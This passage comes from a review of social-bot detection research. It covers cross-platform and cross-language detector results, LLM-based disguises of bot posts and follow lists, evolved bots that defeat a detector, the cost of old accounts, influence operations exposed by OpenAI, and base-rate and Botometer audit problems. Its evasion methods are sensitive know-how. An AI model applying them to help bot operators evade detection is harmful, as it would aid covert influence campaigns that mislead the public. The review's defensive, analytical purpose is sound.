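*BotBuster* (Ng and Carley, 2023) combined ten Twitter datasets with one from Reddit. The Reddit bots were the 500 accounts ranked worst by "bad bot" votes, and the 167 humans came from forums where posting requires some thought.

BotBuster has a separate classifier for each of five kinds of evidence: username, screen name, profile description, metadata and posts. A small neural network sets the weight of each classifier and changes the weights if a field is missing. Before the classifiers run, a rule labels an account a bot if its name or profile contains the word "bot", and human if it is a verified Twitter account.

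The 2024 ensemble added Instagram and used mostly decision trees and similar classifiers instead of neural networks. It averages the probabilities from whichever fields are available. If the bot probability is 0.7 from the username, 0.4 from the description and 0.8 from the posts, the average is 0.63 and the ensemble labels the account a bot.

| Platform | BotBuster, retrained for each dataset (F1) | BotBuster, pooled (F1) | 2024 ensemble, pooled (accuracy) |
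|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, average | 0.678 | 0.735 | 0.829 |
| Reddit | 0.698 | 0.600 | 0.357 |
| Instagram | Not tested | Not tested | 0.603 |

The Twitter averages cover ten datasets for BotBuster and seven for the ensemble. None of these results comes from a transfer test between platforms.

Pooling raised BotBuster's average score on Twitter but lowered its score on Reddit. The drop may be due to chance, since each test used only about 67 Reddit accounts. An F1 of 0.600 is also hard to interpret, because Ng and Carley call the measure micro-F1 in one place and macro-F1 in another. Labeling every Reddit account a bot would give a macro-F1 of 0.43 but a micro-F1 of 0.75 (micro-F1 equals accuracy here).

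On Reddit, the ensemble's accuracy was 0.357, less than half of what it would have got by calling every account a bot, and it detected at most 48% of the bots. It did this poorly even though most of these accounts were probably in its training data, since Ng and Carley trained on 80% of each dataset and tested on all of it. Reddit supplied less than 1% of the pooled accounts, so mistakes on Reddit accounts had little influence on training.

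The ensemble may also have missed the most useful clue, the word "bot" in an account's name. Its username classifier counts letters, digits and punctuation and measures how random the name looks, but it does not check for that word. Ng and Carley report that BotBuster's simple rule applied to 87% of the Reddit accounts, compared with an average of 16% across all the datasets. The 87% probably refers to the bots alone, because otherwise at least 80 of the humans would have had "bot" in their names.

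All 1,862 Instagram accounts were purchased fake followers, so the test measures how many bots the ensemble caught but not how many real Instagram users it would wrongly flag. Catching even 60% of the bots required giving up accuracy on the other platforms. For profile descriptions, Ng and Carley rejected a classifier with an overall accuracy of 0.816 because it got every Instagram account wrong, and chose one with an accuracy of 0.705 instead.

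They then used the ensemble to study posts about the 2020 US election. It classified 35% of the Reddit users and 29% of the Twitter users as bots, so they concluded that bots' discussion of the election was concentrated on Reddit. These figures can't support that conclusion, because the ensemble performed so badly on labelled Reddit accounts.

### Twitter, Mastodon and Bluesky

*Bots into the Fediverse* (Moreno García, Perdomo-Quinteiro and colleagues, 2025) reports the best result for a detector covering several platforms. The model uses profile metadata and text vectors to sort accounts from Twitter, Mastodon and Bluesky into four classes. Its accuracy was 97.39%, higher than that of several graph-based and other detectors. The test appears to have pooled accounts from the three platforms.

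The meaning of this score depends on how the four classes relate to the three platforms. If the classes were Twitter bots, Twitter humans, bots on the other two platforms, and humans on the other two platforms, the model would still have to separate bots from humans. However, it could do so by recognising the platform and applying a different rule to each, which would not help on a new platform. If one class consisted of all the accounts from a single platform, the model could classify those accounts correctly just by recognising the platform.

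The platform is probably easy to recognise, since typical numbers of followers, hashtags and shares differ between networks. The overall accuracy does not rule out either possibility. Separate scores for bots and humans on each platform would help, and a test on a platform left out of training would be better. The public dataset can't be used to decide between the two possibilities, because it covers only Mastodon and labels accounts only as bot or non-bot. GATV (2026), the researchers' group in Madrid, describes the model as identifying "different types of accounts".

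The labels are a more serious limitation. The new accounts from Mastodon and Bluesky are self-identified bots and non-bots. Self-identified bots often say in their profiles that they are bots, and the model's input includes a vector of the profile description, so the model could score well by recognising these declarations. Any hidden bots in the data would probably be labelled as non-bots, and training would push the model towards classifying similar accounts as human.

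Covert campaigns operate on Mastodon. IFTAS's *Coordinated Pro-Russian Propaganda Network Targeting ActivityPub and ATProto Services* describes a network of fake accounts that the organisation has tracked since September 2025. The accounts post large volumes of pro-Russian messages and link to Telegram channels. CheckFirst's *Roska bridge* (2026) collected information on thousands of such accounts, which use a "bridge" to make their Mastodon posts also appear on Bluesky.

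CheckFirst studied coordinated fake accounts and found that Bluesky seemed to moderate some of them, while Mastodon's moderators consistently failed to stop them. Each Mastodon server has its own moderators, so removing an account from one server does not remove similar accounts from the others. Coordinated fake accounts are not necessarily bots, but if software runs these, a detector trained on declared bots had no comparable examples in its training data.

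### One community on Reddit

*Pioneering Bot Detection on Polish Reddit at the Comment Level* (Matyjaszek, 2026) presents a detector built for a single community. The detector classifies one comment at a time, using 140 features of the text, username and posting time, along with whether the account is banned.

Matyjaszek started with about 10 million comments from forums that are at least partly in Polish, and kept those that contained phrases such as "I'm a bot" or "beep boop" or came from accounts with "bot" in the username. This left 40,791 comments by 1,418 accounts. Manual checks identified 411 of the accounts as bots, which had written 58% of the comments.

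The best classifier had an F1 of 0.998 when Matyjaszek split the comments at random. When it was trained on comments up to the end of 2024 and tested on those from January to November 2025, its F1 was 0.981. Most of the drop came from missed bots, as recall fell from 0.998 to 0.967.

The human comments were not especially easy to classify, because many came from people who accused others of being bots or jokingly imitated them, and a search for "beep boop" would have flagged those too. But because of the selection rule, most of the bots in the dataset openly said they were bots. One of the most useful features was whether words from the username appeared in the comment, as when an account called "videobot" writes "video". An operator trying to hide a bot would be unlikely to leave such clues.

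The random split also made the test easier. Matyjaszek shuffled comments instead of accounts, and each bot had written 58 comments on average, so most bots probably had comments in both the training and test sets. Many of the bots active in 2025 had probably been active earlier, so the later test may have had the same problem. Putting all of an account's comments in either the training set or the test set would show how well the classifier detects bots it wasn't trained on.

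Some of the features would not work on other platforms. Carets were a sign of a bot, presumably because Reddit bots use them to put their notices in small raised text. Polish words were a sign of a human, partly because many of the bots wrote in English, but on an English-language forum, writing in English would not suggest that an account is a bot. Matyjaszek argues that detectors designed to work on any platform lose accuracy by leaving out such local signals. This is plausible, but the 2024 ensemble's poor result on Reddit does not prove it, because that test used different bots and humans.

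### Training on one platform and testing on another

Much of the research on transfer uses only Twitter data. *BotTrans* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is based on the premise that bots behave consistently across platforms, but the ten networks in its experiments all come from three Twitter datasets. BotTrans is a graph detector that trains on labelled accounts from some networks and unlabelled accounts from the test network. It gives more weight to the labelled networks that most resemble the test network, and raises an account's score if the account differs from its neighbours.

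BotTrans had an average AUC of 0.80 with two training networks and 0.85 with nine, compared with 0.70 and 0.75 for an ordinary graph network. The ordinary graph network's F1 also depended on which training networks were used. It was 0.69 with the two most suitable and 0.60 with the two least suitable, and Shi and colleagues say that suitability is hard to predict. *Boosting Bot Detection via Heterophily-Aware Representation Learning and Prototype-Guided Cluster Discovery* also reports that trained graph detectors generalised poorly between ten communities in a single dataset. Transfer is therefore difficult even when the platform and the available fields stay the same.

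Qiao and colleagues used domain-adversarial training to hide an account's time period. The same method could also hide its platform, but missing fields might still reveal the platform.

Trokhymovych and colleagues tested transfer between platforms by training on Reddit and Telegram and testing on Fox8-23, which comes from Twitter. Their fine-tuned classifiers did poorly on single posts but separated bot accounts from human ones well, with AUCs of at least 0.94. These are the most encouraging transfer results so far. Because the classifiers use only text, missing profile fields can't affect them. But they detect AI-written text rather than automation, and all the bots in the test came from the fox8 botnet.

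A detector can still perform poorly on a platform included in its training data. The classifier trained on MultiSocial, which includes Twitter posts, had an AUC of only 0.744 on the Twitter accounts in Fox8-23.

*MultiSocial* (Macko, Kopal and colleagues, 2024) contains about 58,000 human texts in 22 languages from Telegram, Twitter, Discord, WhatsApp and Gab, a smaller social network. Seven language models paraphrased each text. Detectors fine-tuned on the whole collection reached AUCs of up to 0.977 in a pooled test. Macko and colleagues also compared training on different platforms and concluded that the choice of training platform matters.

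Even detectors that had not trained on any of the platforms did worse on some than on others. On English texts, five training-free detectors averaged an AUC of 0.90 on Discord, 0.81 on Telegram and 0.76 on Gab. The same seven models paraphrased the texts from every platform, so the difference must come largely from the original human texts, including their length and style.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained an account-level detector on X and tested it on Weibo or TikTok, or the reverse. Wang and colleagues say TRACE-Bot may have trouble with other platforms and languages, and they list a dataset of LLM-driven bots from Weibo as future work. The bridged accounts on Mastodon and Bluesky could provide a cleaner test than most, because each has the same operator and much the same posts on both networks. A change in an account's score would therefore come mainly from differences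 in profile data and in how other users respond.

### Differences between languages

Language can affect accuracy even on a single platform. On Telegram texts, Macko and colleagues' five training-free detectors had an average AUC of 0.91 in Hungarian, 0.81 in English and 0.62 in Catalan. Hungarian was easier than English even though detectors and the models behind them are often trained mostly on English. Such a model may assign especially low probability to people's informal Hungarian, which would make it easier to distinguish from a paraphrase.

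In another language, an English-only detector can do worse than guessing. Macko and colleagues tested a RoBERTa detector that OpenAI released in 2019. Its AUC was 0.52 in English, 0.74 in Greek and 0.13 in Hungarian. In Hungarian, it usually gave human-written text a higher AI score than machine-written text, and moving the cut-off would not fix that.

Training on several languages helps a great deal. Trokhymovych and colleagues tested their classifiers on messages in 17 languages, and the fine-tuned ones had AUCs above 0.90 in every language except Chinese. The table compares Chinese with the other 16.

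| Detector | Chinese | Lowest of the other 16 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 0.733 | 0.932 (Persian) | 0.984 (French) |
| Fine-tuned mBERT | 0.703 | 0.906 (Persian) | 0.977 (English and French) |
| Handcrafted language features | 0.716 | 0.760 (Korean) | 0.909 (English) |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.565 | 0.600 (Japanese) | 0.749 (Russian) |
| Classifier trained on MultiSocial | 0.440 | 0.589 (Japanese) | 0.780 (Arabic) |

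Trokhymovych and colleagues do not explain the result for Chinese. A shortage of Chinese training data can't be the whole reason, because Fast-DetectGPT needs no labelled examples and also did worst in Chinese, even though it ran on Qwen models, which come from a Chinese company and handle the language well.

Chinese does not seem inherently harder either. In the experiments by Macko and colleagues, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUC of 0.74 in Chinese, the same as its score across all languages. The cause may therefore lie in the Chinese messages that Trokhymovych and colleagues collected. Some may have been unusually short, or automated accounts may have written some of the supposedly human ones.

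The other language differences are uncertain for a similar reason. The data came from 20 Reddit forums covering 15 languages and 16 Telegram chats covering 13, so most languages had only one forum or chat per platform. Persian may have scored lower than French because of the language itself, or because of the subjects and habits of the few groups sampled.

These results concern AI-written text, and there is less evidence on how language affects detectors that classify whole accounts. Matyjaszek reports that Varol and colleagues found in 2017 that their classifier was less accurate on non-English tweets, so they added a version that used only language-independent features. Matyjaszek also cites a 2020 study by Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, which found that Botometer could be less accurate on accounts that do not post in English.

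## How bot operators adapt and which signals survive

Adaptation is a change that operators make because a detector exists. The fox8 operator would have been adapting, for example, if they had started deleting tweets that contained ChatGPT's refusals so that researchers couldn't find them by searching. A change that would have happened without any detector is drift. For example, a botnet's owner might replace a set of templates with a language model because the model is cheaper, and an old detector may then miss the new posts.

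Drift can make bots easier or harder to find, but adaptation by their operators always makes them harder. Retraining on recent accounts usually helps with drift, but it also gives operators a reason to change again. A test on existing accounts can't measure the effect of adaptation, because the operators of those bots had not yet responded to the detector.

Bots can also seem to adapt when no operator has changed anything. If a platform removes the clumsiest bots every month, the remaining ones will be harder to detect on average. So good evidence of adaptation would be a statement from the operators, or a change in bots' behavior on the specific features a detector uses, soon after the detector is introduced.

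### Three generations of bots

Cresci divides the bots of the 2010s into three waves.

| Period | Typical bot | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Until about 2011 | Few personal details or connections, repetitive messages | Classifiers that judged one account at a time worked well |
| From about 2011 | Detailed profile, many connections, more varied messages | A new classifier worked at first, and bots that followed each other formed visible networks |
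| From 2016 | Stolen name and photo, real friends, a few harmful posts among many neutral ones | The same classifier failed, and researchers increasingly compared accounts with each other |

Cresci argues that early detectors forced developers to respond. This fits the pattern, since each wave of bots lacked some of the features that had exposed the previous one. But the review calls the classifier's failure anecdotal evidence and does not cite operators explaining their choices. An account posing as a voter in Rome would need a face, a biography and some friends to persuade people even if no detector existed. The low removal rate for newer bots shows that they survived longer, but it does not explain why their owners designed them that way.

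OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It describes a group that probably worked for a Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. The group used ChatGPT to write and edit its work reports, which discussed keeping accounts active by anticipating enforcement and hiding coordination from Facebook. The group also uploaded a separate document describing accounts designed to evade platforms' detection systems.

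These documents show that the operators tried to avoid detection, but not that they succeeded. The operators were responding to the platforms' own systems, not to academic detectors. It is also unclear how many of their accounts were bots, since the group asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions, but people may have done much of the posting.

### Simulating the next generation

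Researchers usually build a new detector only after someone notices a new kind of bot, so its operators are fairly safe for a while. In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Cresci, Petrocchi and colleagues (2019) tried to shorten this period by simulating bots that did not exist yet.

Researchers started from the detector that had caught most of the Rome bots by comparing accounts' sequences of actions. They used a genetic algorithm to make random changes to the sequences of a group of bots, combine parts of different groups and keep the results that most resembled a group of real users. After thousands of rounds, the bots shared about as much behaviour with each other as real users did.

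The detector's F1 fell from 0.923 on the original bots to 0.298 on the evolved ones. It flagged 21% of the evolved bots and 20% of the humans, so it was no better than guessing. Detectors had begun comparing accounts with each other in response to the third wave of bots, and this experiment showed that operators could in principle defeat that method too.

However, the evolved bots had a new weakness. Real users favour some actions over others, whereas the evolved bots tweeted, replied and retweeted about equally often. Cresci and colleagues measured this by normalised entropy:

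*H* = −Σₖ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ / log 3

Here *p*ₖ is the share of an account's actions of type *k*. An account that splits its actions equally among the three types scores 1, and one with 65% tweets, 17.5% replies and 17.5% retweets scores 0.81. The evolved bots averaged about 1 and the humans 0.8.

A detector could add entropy to its features, but an operator could then imitate that too. The simulation also made evasion easier than it would be in practice, because the algorithm could use the detector's own similarity measure and the bots did not have to achieve anything. Real bots that promote a candidate have to mention the candidate, usually at about the same time as each other.

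### The argument against relying on text

Many researchers now argue that detection should no longer depend mainly on what accounts write. The argument has four premises:

1. A language model can disguise a bot's posts cheaply without defeating their purpose.
2. The disguise makes detectors that read text unreliable.
3. Other evidence, such as an account's age and follower links, is much harder to fake.
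4. That evidence is enough to separate bots from people.

The first premise is fairly well supported. Feng and colleagues had language models rewrite bots' text to seem human, then used GPT-4 to compare the results with the originals, and found that the rewritten versions generally kept the original content. The evidence for the other three premises is weaker.

### Rewritten text and edited follow lists

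Feng and colleagues tested several ways of disguising bots on TwiBot-20. Some changed the bots' text, for example by imitating human posts or using feedback from a separate classifier. Others changed which accounts the bots followed. The table gives each detector's lowest accuracy under each type of disguise.

| Disguise | Text detector | BotRGCN | Tuned ChatGPT ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.755 | 0.737 | 0.899 |
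| Rewritten text | 0.649 | 0.702 | 0.850 |
| Edited follow list | Not applicable | 0.596 | 0.863 |
| Text and follow list | 0.649 | 0.571 | 0.850 |

The paper reports that disguises lowered existing detectors' performance by up to 29.6% in relative terms. The largest drop came from edited follow lists, when a Llama model chose which accounts the bots should follow and unfollow and BotRGCN's F1 fell from 0.766 to 0.539. Rewriting text alone never lowered BotRGCN's accuracy by more than 3.5 percentage points. The 29.6% figure therefore doesn't show that language models defeat text detection, although it is often taken as evidence of that.

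A bot's operator can change which accounts it follows in seconds, but it is harder to control which accounts follow the bot. BotRGCN, a graph-based detector, uses both kinds of link, so operators can easily change part of its input.

The text detector's accuracy fell by more than ten points, which supports the second premise, but the size of the fall is uncertain. Feng and colleagues call this detector BotPercent, but its accuracy and F1 before the bots were disguised match those of a RoBERTa detector elsewhere in the paper, where BotPercent scores 0.845. After one kind of rewriting, its accuracy fell from 0.755 to 0.689 while its F1 rose from 0.731 to 0.737. This should be impossible if the detector uses only an account's own text, because only the bots were edited. Its classifications of humans should have stayed the same, so accuracy and F1 should have moved in the same direction. The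 scores with and without a disguise may come from different versions of the detector or test set.

The tuned ChatGPT ensemble held up best, losing about 2.4 points of accuracy on average across all the disguises, compared with 8.2 for the text detector and 5.7 for BotRGCN. This is probably partly because four of its five predictors also used metadata, which the disguises didn't change. The most effective text disguise also relied on feedback from an encoder, a different kind of detector from the ensemble. Operators who could query the ensemble itself might reduce its accuracy further.

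Rewriting a bot's text to disguise it can also make the bot easier to detect. Two of the four kinds of rewriting by ChatGPT slightly raised the accuracy of the tuned ChatGPT detector that used text and metadata, from 0.862 to 0.875 and 0.879. ChatGPT-based detectors generally did better against ChatGPT's rewriting than against Llama's, and Feng and colleagues suggest that models may recognise traces of their own output.

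### Giving bots human text

*CSC* (Qian, Zhao and Niu, 2026) tested a more extreme disguise. Its detector, also called CSC, has separate classifiers for text, profile, behaviour and follower links. It rescales their scores to make them comparable, then takes a weighted average. If an account scores 0.2 for text but 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8 for the rest, equal weights give it 0.6, so suspicious behaviour and follower links can outweigh convincing posts.

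In the test, the researchers replaced the text of selected TwiBot-22 bots with similar text written by humans. The text classifier's F1 fell from 0.922 to 0.678, and the share of bots it caught fell from 100% to 60%. The follower-link classifier and the combined detector remained stable.

This shows that a combined detector can still work after losing one kind of evidence. The researchers left follower links, profiles and behaviour unchanged, so the test doesn't show that links are harder to disguise than text. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test disguising several kinds of evidence at once. When Feng and colleagues altered follow lists, BotRGCN's accuracy fell sharply.

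The choice of bots also exaggerates how far the text classifier's detection rate can normally fall. The classifier caught every one of these bots before the change, whereas even the full CSC system had an F1 of only 0.596 on the ordinary TwiBot-22 test. These bots were apparently unusually easy to identify by their text.

The 60% is also puzzling. Because the two classes were equal in size, the scores imply that the text classifier wrongly flagged about 17% of the humans. If the bots' new text had been typical human text, the classifier should have flagged a similar share of the bots. The new text may have been similar enough to the original to keep the same suspicious topics, in which case the classifier was partly detecting what the bots posted about.

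CSC also has a component that looks for disagreement between the other classifiers, such as human-sounding text from an account with suspicious links. In theory, a bot's convincing text could then help expose it, but on 100,000 TwiBot-22 accounts the component corrected 102 wrong verdicts and reversed 50 correct ones, a net gain of 52.

### Evidence that text still works

Text was the most useful single signal in some of the same experiments. On the ordinary TwiBot-22 test, CSC's text classifier had a higher F1 and AUC than its classifiers for profiles, behaviour or follower links. On BotSim-24, whose bots used GPT-4o-mini, text alone gave an F1 of 0.994, compared with 0.987 for behaviour and links.

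This score, like TRACE-Bot's on the same dataset, is probably too optimistic, because Qian and colleagues trained and tested on accounts from a single simulation. Still, a classifier trained on examples of these bots could recognise them despite their fluent writing.

The experiments by Trokhymovych et al. are stronger evidence, because their fine-tuned classifiers still recognised posts that imitated particular people. Averaging over posts also let them identify the fox8 accounts, but the operator of those accounts had made little effort to disguise anything.

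The second premise is therefore too strong. Rewriting posts can defeat a text detector that wasn't trained on that kind of rewriting, but a detector that was may still catch them. Operators can respond by switching models or by testing posts against a detector before publishing them. No study has followed operators and detectors through many rounds of adaptation with both using current models.

### Account history

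*Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection*, by Gaurang Katyal, provides the strongest support for the fourth premise. Katyal used 2,432 Twitter accounts from 2017 and 2018, including 1,045 bots. Random forests had an AUC of 0.977 with 24 features such as account age, follower counts and profile completeness, 0.830 with 12 text features, and 0.981 with both sets combined.

These results understate what text can contribute. The text features were simple counts, such as the number of links, hashtags and exclamation marks, taken from the profile description and a single tweet. No language model was used to capture the meaning of the words, and the features were not averaged over several posts.

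Katyal then disguised the bots' tweets by mechanically removing some links, hashtags, mentions and capital letters. This lowered the text classifier's AUC on a held-out test set from 0.842 to 0.785. In a harsher test, Katyal replaced the text features with values drawn from the human accounts, and the AUC fell to 0.466. The history classifier's AUC stayed at 0.981 throughout.

The history classifier's results could not have changed, because neither test altered its inputs. Replacing the bots' history features with human values would have ruined it in much the same way. The experiment does not show how difficult or expensive that replacement would be for a real operator.

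The human accounts also raise doubts about the 0.977. About 46% of them were verified, compared with 1% of the bots, and few ordinary users had a badge before Twitter began selling them. Katyal's averages correspond to a typical human with about 9,800 followers and a typical bot with about 175. The dataset therefore seems to contain many celebrities and organisations, which are much easier to distinguish from obscure bots than ordinary people are.

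When Katyal removed the badge and the other profile-completeness features, the AUC fell only from 0.981 to 0.980. But follower counts and account age still distinguished famous people from bots, so the problem remains. A fairer test would use ordinary users with a few hundred followers.

### What an old account costs

Operators can't change the creation date a platform reports for an account, but they can buy or steal an old account, or create one and wait. Katyal excludes all three methods when defining the attacker, but acknowledges that there is a grey market for old accounts.

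Some operators already have old accounts. Most of the fox8 bots were over seven years old, whereas the humans in Katyal's dataset averaged 6.6 years and the bots 3.9. Judged by age alone, the fox8 bots would have looked human, but their low follower counts would still have been evidence against them. Operators can buy followers cheaply, but doing so adds links to other fake accounts that a graph detector might find.

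A bot operator who steals an account gets its real followers and posting history. The evidence of theft is then a sudden change in behaviour, such as six years of posts about a hobby followed by six weeks of political messages. Cresci describes a detector that profiles each account's normal behaviour and looks for departures from it. But genuine users also change jobs, languages and interests, and an election can make anyone post about politics.

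Letting an account age before using it costs little money, but it delays a campaign. A language model reduces the work involved because it can write years of harmless posts and replies. Much of an account's history is text it has posted. This weakens the argument for using history to detect bots, which assumes that language models make only text easier to produce.

Even an imperfect signal can raise an operator's costs. If a campaign needs *N* accounts, and each costs *c* and survives for *T* days, replacing them costs *Nc*/*T* a day. With 1,000 accounts at a hypothetical $5 each, that is $50 a day if they last 100 days and $500 if they last ten. The higher cost might put a spammer out of business but would barely matter to a government. Katyal gives no prices for old accounts, so the third premise is plausible for small operators but unproven for well-funded ones.

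### What exposed operations in 2025 and 2026

Mistakes and internal records exposed several recent campaigns. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian campaign built around a research centre and an Iranian one built around invented journalists. Huo (2026) reports in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that the Russian operatives used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses. These updates revealed campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

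A bot detector would have been little help against the main parts of either operation. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), the Russian centre employed people in Latin America who apparently believed it was genuine, and they wrote much of its published research. The Iranian operators placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets under seven false names. They also generated social media comments in bulk, the activity most likely to involve bots, but these attracted little attention.

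An earlier Russian campaign also used a respectable front, the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts that promoted the institute. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, reports that the campaign attributed academic research to the wrong people. Checking with the named researchers could reveal the false attributions, but judging whether the text was AI-written could not.

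Public behaviour was more useful in one of the Chinese campaigns that OpenAI reported in June 2026. ChatGPT users generated comments and cartoons about American technology policy, and a group of X accounts published them. OpenAI also identified a second group of X accounts that falsely claimed their ChatGPT data had been stolen. None of the accounts in the second group appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so searching for such text would not have linked them to the campaign.

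The second group appeared to be linked to the first because its accounts repeatedly interacted with the first group's on X, and accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours of each other. All the accounts that quoted the post were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers, and X appears to have suspended them independently. Account history was useful here because these operators had not bought or stolen convincing old accounts.

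Coordination is hard to hide completely because many campaigns depend on it. Accounts that never promote the same message or each other are less suspicious but also less useful for making a view look popular. Cresci warns that detectors can still miss small, loosely coordinated groups and wrongly flag people who organise themselves closely. The volunteers who post a campaign's AI-written messages could be wrongly flagged in this way, since they are coordinated but not automated.

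An operation can continue after it is exposed. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian campaign that returned after the company reported it in October 2024. The operators also tried to make videos with other companies' AI tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use different models at different stages of a campaign and rarely keep to one platform. A detector that recognises only one model's style, or that covers only X, would therefore detect only part of such a campaign.

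These cases can't show which signals work best overall, because OpenAI can investigate only operators who use its products. Nearly every case it reports draws on its records of what those operators asked for, which no outside researcher has. OpenAI also notes that China's strategy for such operations emphasises open-weight models run on local computers. Models run this way leave no records with an AI company, so investigators would have to rely on the accounts' public behaviour or on evidence from the platforms.

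## False accusations, base rates and calibration

When bots are rare, a good detector can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags, even if bot operators never adapt. On a benchmark that is half bots, a detector that catches 90% of bots and wrongly flags 5% of humans is correct for 95% of the accounts it flags. The table shows how that figure falls as bots become rarer among 100,000 accounts.

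| Share of bots | Bots flagged | Humans flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 15% | 13,500 | 4,250 | 76% |
| 5% | 4,500 | 4,750 | 49% |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |

The detector is equally good in every row. If *r* is its recall, *f* its false positive rate and π the base rate, then

precision = *r*π / (*r*π + *f*(1 − π))

A flag multiplies the odds that an account is a bot by *r*/*f*, which is 18 here. If 5% of accounts are bots, the odds start at 1 to 19 and rise to 18 to 19, slightly worse than even. For 95% of its flags to be correct when only 1% of accounts are bots, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 2,100 humans.

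A base rate of 5% is plausible, since Twitter itself put its share of bots at around 5% in 2021. Benchmarks usually have a far higher share. When Qiao and colleagues tested MGDIL on Fox8-23, 80% of the accounts were bots, and about 97% of the accounts it flagged were bots. With the same error rates but only 5% bots in the dataset, 27% of the flagged accounts would be bots.

### Turning a score into a probability

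A score is calibrated if it matches the actual share of bots, so that 70% of the accounts scoring 0.7 are bots. Botometer's raw score was the share of its decision trees that classified the account as a bot, which is not the probability that the account is one. *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2019) reports that users often misread a score of 0.3 as a 30% chance that the account was a bot, or as a sign that it was 30% automated.

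In 2018 the developers recalibrated the scores with Platt scaling, which fits a curve to the raw scores *s* of labelled accounts:

*c* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*as* + *b*))

The constants *a* and *b* are chosen to bring *c* close to the observed share of bots. To check the result, Yang and colleagues sorted accounts into 20 bins by score and compared each bin's average score with its share of bots. Platt scaling keeps the accounts in the same order, so it leaves the AUC unchanged.

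The match holds only where bots are as common as they were among the labelled accounts, which Yang and colleagues describe as roughly half bots. For a population with a different base rate π′, the odds need correcting:

*c*′/(1 − *c*′) = *c*/(1 − *c*) × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]

| Score calibrated on half bots | Probability with 15% bots | With 5% bots | With 1% bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 15% | 5% | 1% |
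| 0.90 | 61% | 32% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 84% | 50% |

Botometer made this kind of correction in a second number, the Complete Automation Probability (CAP), by assuming that 15% of accounts were bots. One base rate can't suit every sample, and Yang and colleagues note that a sample of suspicious accounts would need a higher one. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, add that the 15% figure was based on an earlier Botometer version's classifications, which nobody had checked by hand.

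The correction also assumes that bots and humans each get the same spread of scores as before. If humans on a new platform tend to score higher than humans in the training data, changing π won't help, and someone has to label accounts from that platform and refit the curve.

### Choosing a cut-off

The best cut-off depends on the cost of each kind of error. If wrongly flagging a person costs *C*f and missing a bot costs *C*m, flagging an account is worthwhile when the probability that it is a bot exceeds

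*t* = *C*f / (*C*f + *C*m)

With equal costs, *t* is 0.5. If wrongly flagging a person is 19 times as bad as missing a bot, *t* is 0.95.

This cut-off applies to the true probability that an account is a bot, so the equivalent cut-off on a previously calibrated score changes with the base rate. If the score was calibrated on data that was half bots, a true probability of 0.5 corresponds to a score of 0.95 when 5% of accounts are bots and 0.99 when 1% are. When 5% are bots, a true probability of 0.95 corresponds to a score of 0.997. Few detectors have enough training data to distinguish a score of 0.997 from one of 0.98.

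Users also disagree about which kind of error is worse. Yang and colleagues surveyed 731 visitors to Botometer's website in 2018 and found that occasional users worried more about false positives, while frequent users worried more about missed bots. They suggest that an occasional user might be checking their own account, while a frequent user might be an advertiser counting a celebrity's fake followers.

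### Audits of Botometer

Most audits of deployed bot detectors examine Botometer, and the main ones tested versions from 2019 or earlier. In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) used Botometer to score 4,134 accounts every day for three months in 2019. The accounts, most of which should have been easy to classify, included German and American politicians, declared bots, and hand-labelled accounts collected by Varol and colleagues.

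Botometer's AUC was 0.85. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then resampled the accounts so that 15% were bots and applied the cut-off of 0.76 used in an earlier study of German elections. Of the flagged accounts, 41% were human, and Botometer missed 80% of the bots. These figures imply that Botometer wrongly flagged only about 2.5% of the human accounts. If 5% of the accounts had been bots and the error rates had stayed the same, about 70% of the flags would have been wrong.

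Accuracy varied between groups of people. Botometer separated the declared bots from members of the US Congress with an AUC of 0.93, but from German members of parliament with an AUC of only 0.77. The bots were the same in both tests, so the difference must come from the politicians' scores. Language is one possible reason, although this version of the score was supposed to be language-independent. Inactivity is another, because most of the politicians Botometer wrongly flagged had hardly tweeted during the study.

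Scores also changed from day to day. Over the three months, 27% of the declared bots and 7% of the German politicians crossed the 0.76 cut-off at least once, compared with only 0.6% of members of Congress. A study that scored accounts on a single day might therefore have classified some of them differently a week later.

In May 2019, Gallwitz and Kreil scored 521,991 followers of German political parties and found that 52% exceeded the same cut-off of 0.76. They chose 109 of these accounts at regular intervals from a sorted list, inspected them by hand, and concluded that none was a bot. More than a fifth of the 109 had tweeted only once, and one belonged to a woman who had asked Microsoft for help with her account in 2017.

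Gallwitz and Kreil's second sample came from a study of vaccine-related tweets, in which Botometer had flagged 197,971 of about 5.1 million accounts. They selected 132 of the flagged accounts, but 11 no longer existed. They judged that people ran 116 of the remaining 121. Many of these people used their real names and had relevant qualifications, including a paediatrician in California, a public health officer in Uganda and a former director at the World Health Organization. The other five accounts used some automation, but none spread vaccine-critical information.

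If the sample is representative, about 96% of Botometer's flags were wrong, even though it wrongly flagged only about 4% of the people in the study. The two rates differ so much because the base rate of bots was evidently very low.

Other tools could not settle which accounts were bots. *Bot, or not?* (2021) applied Botometer, a second classifier called Tweetbotornot and a rule for "heavy automation" to 122,884 accounts in political discussions in five Western democracies. Estimates of how common and how active bots were depended strongly on the method. At least one of the three methods must be wrong, but their disagreement alone can't show which.

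### The reply from Botometer's developers

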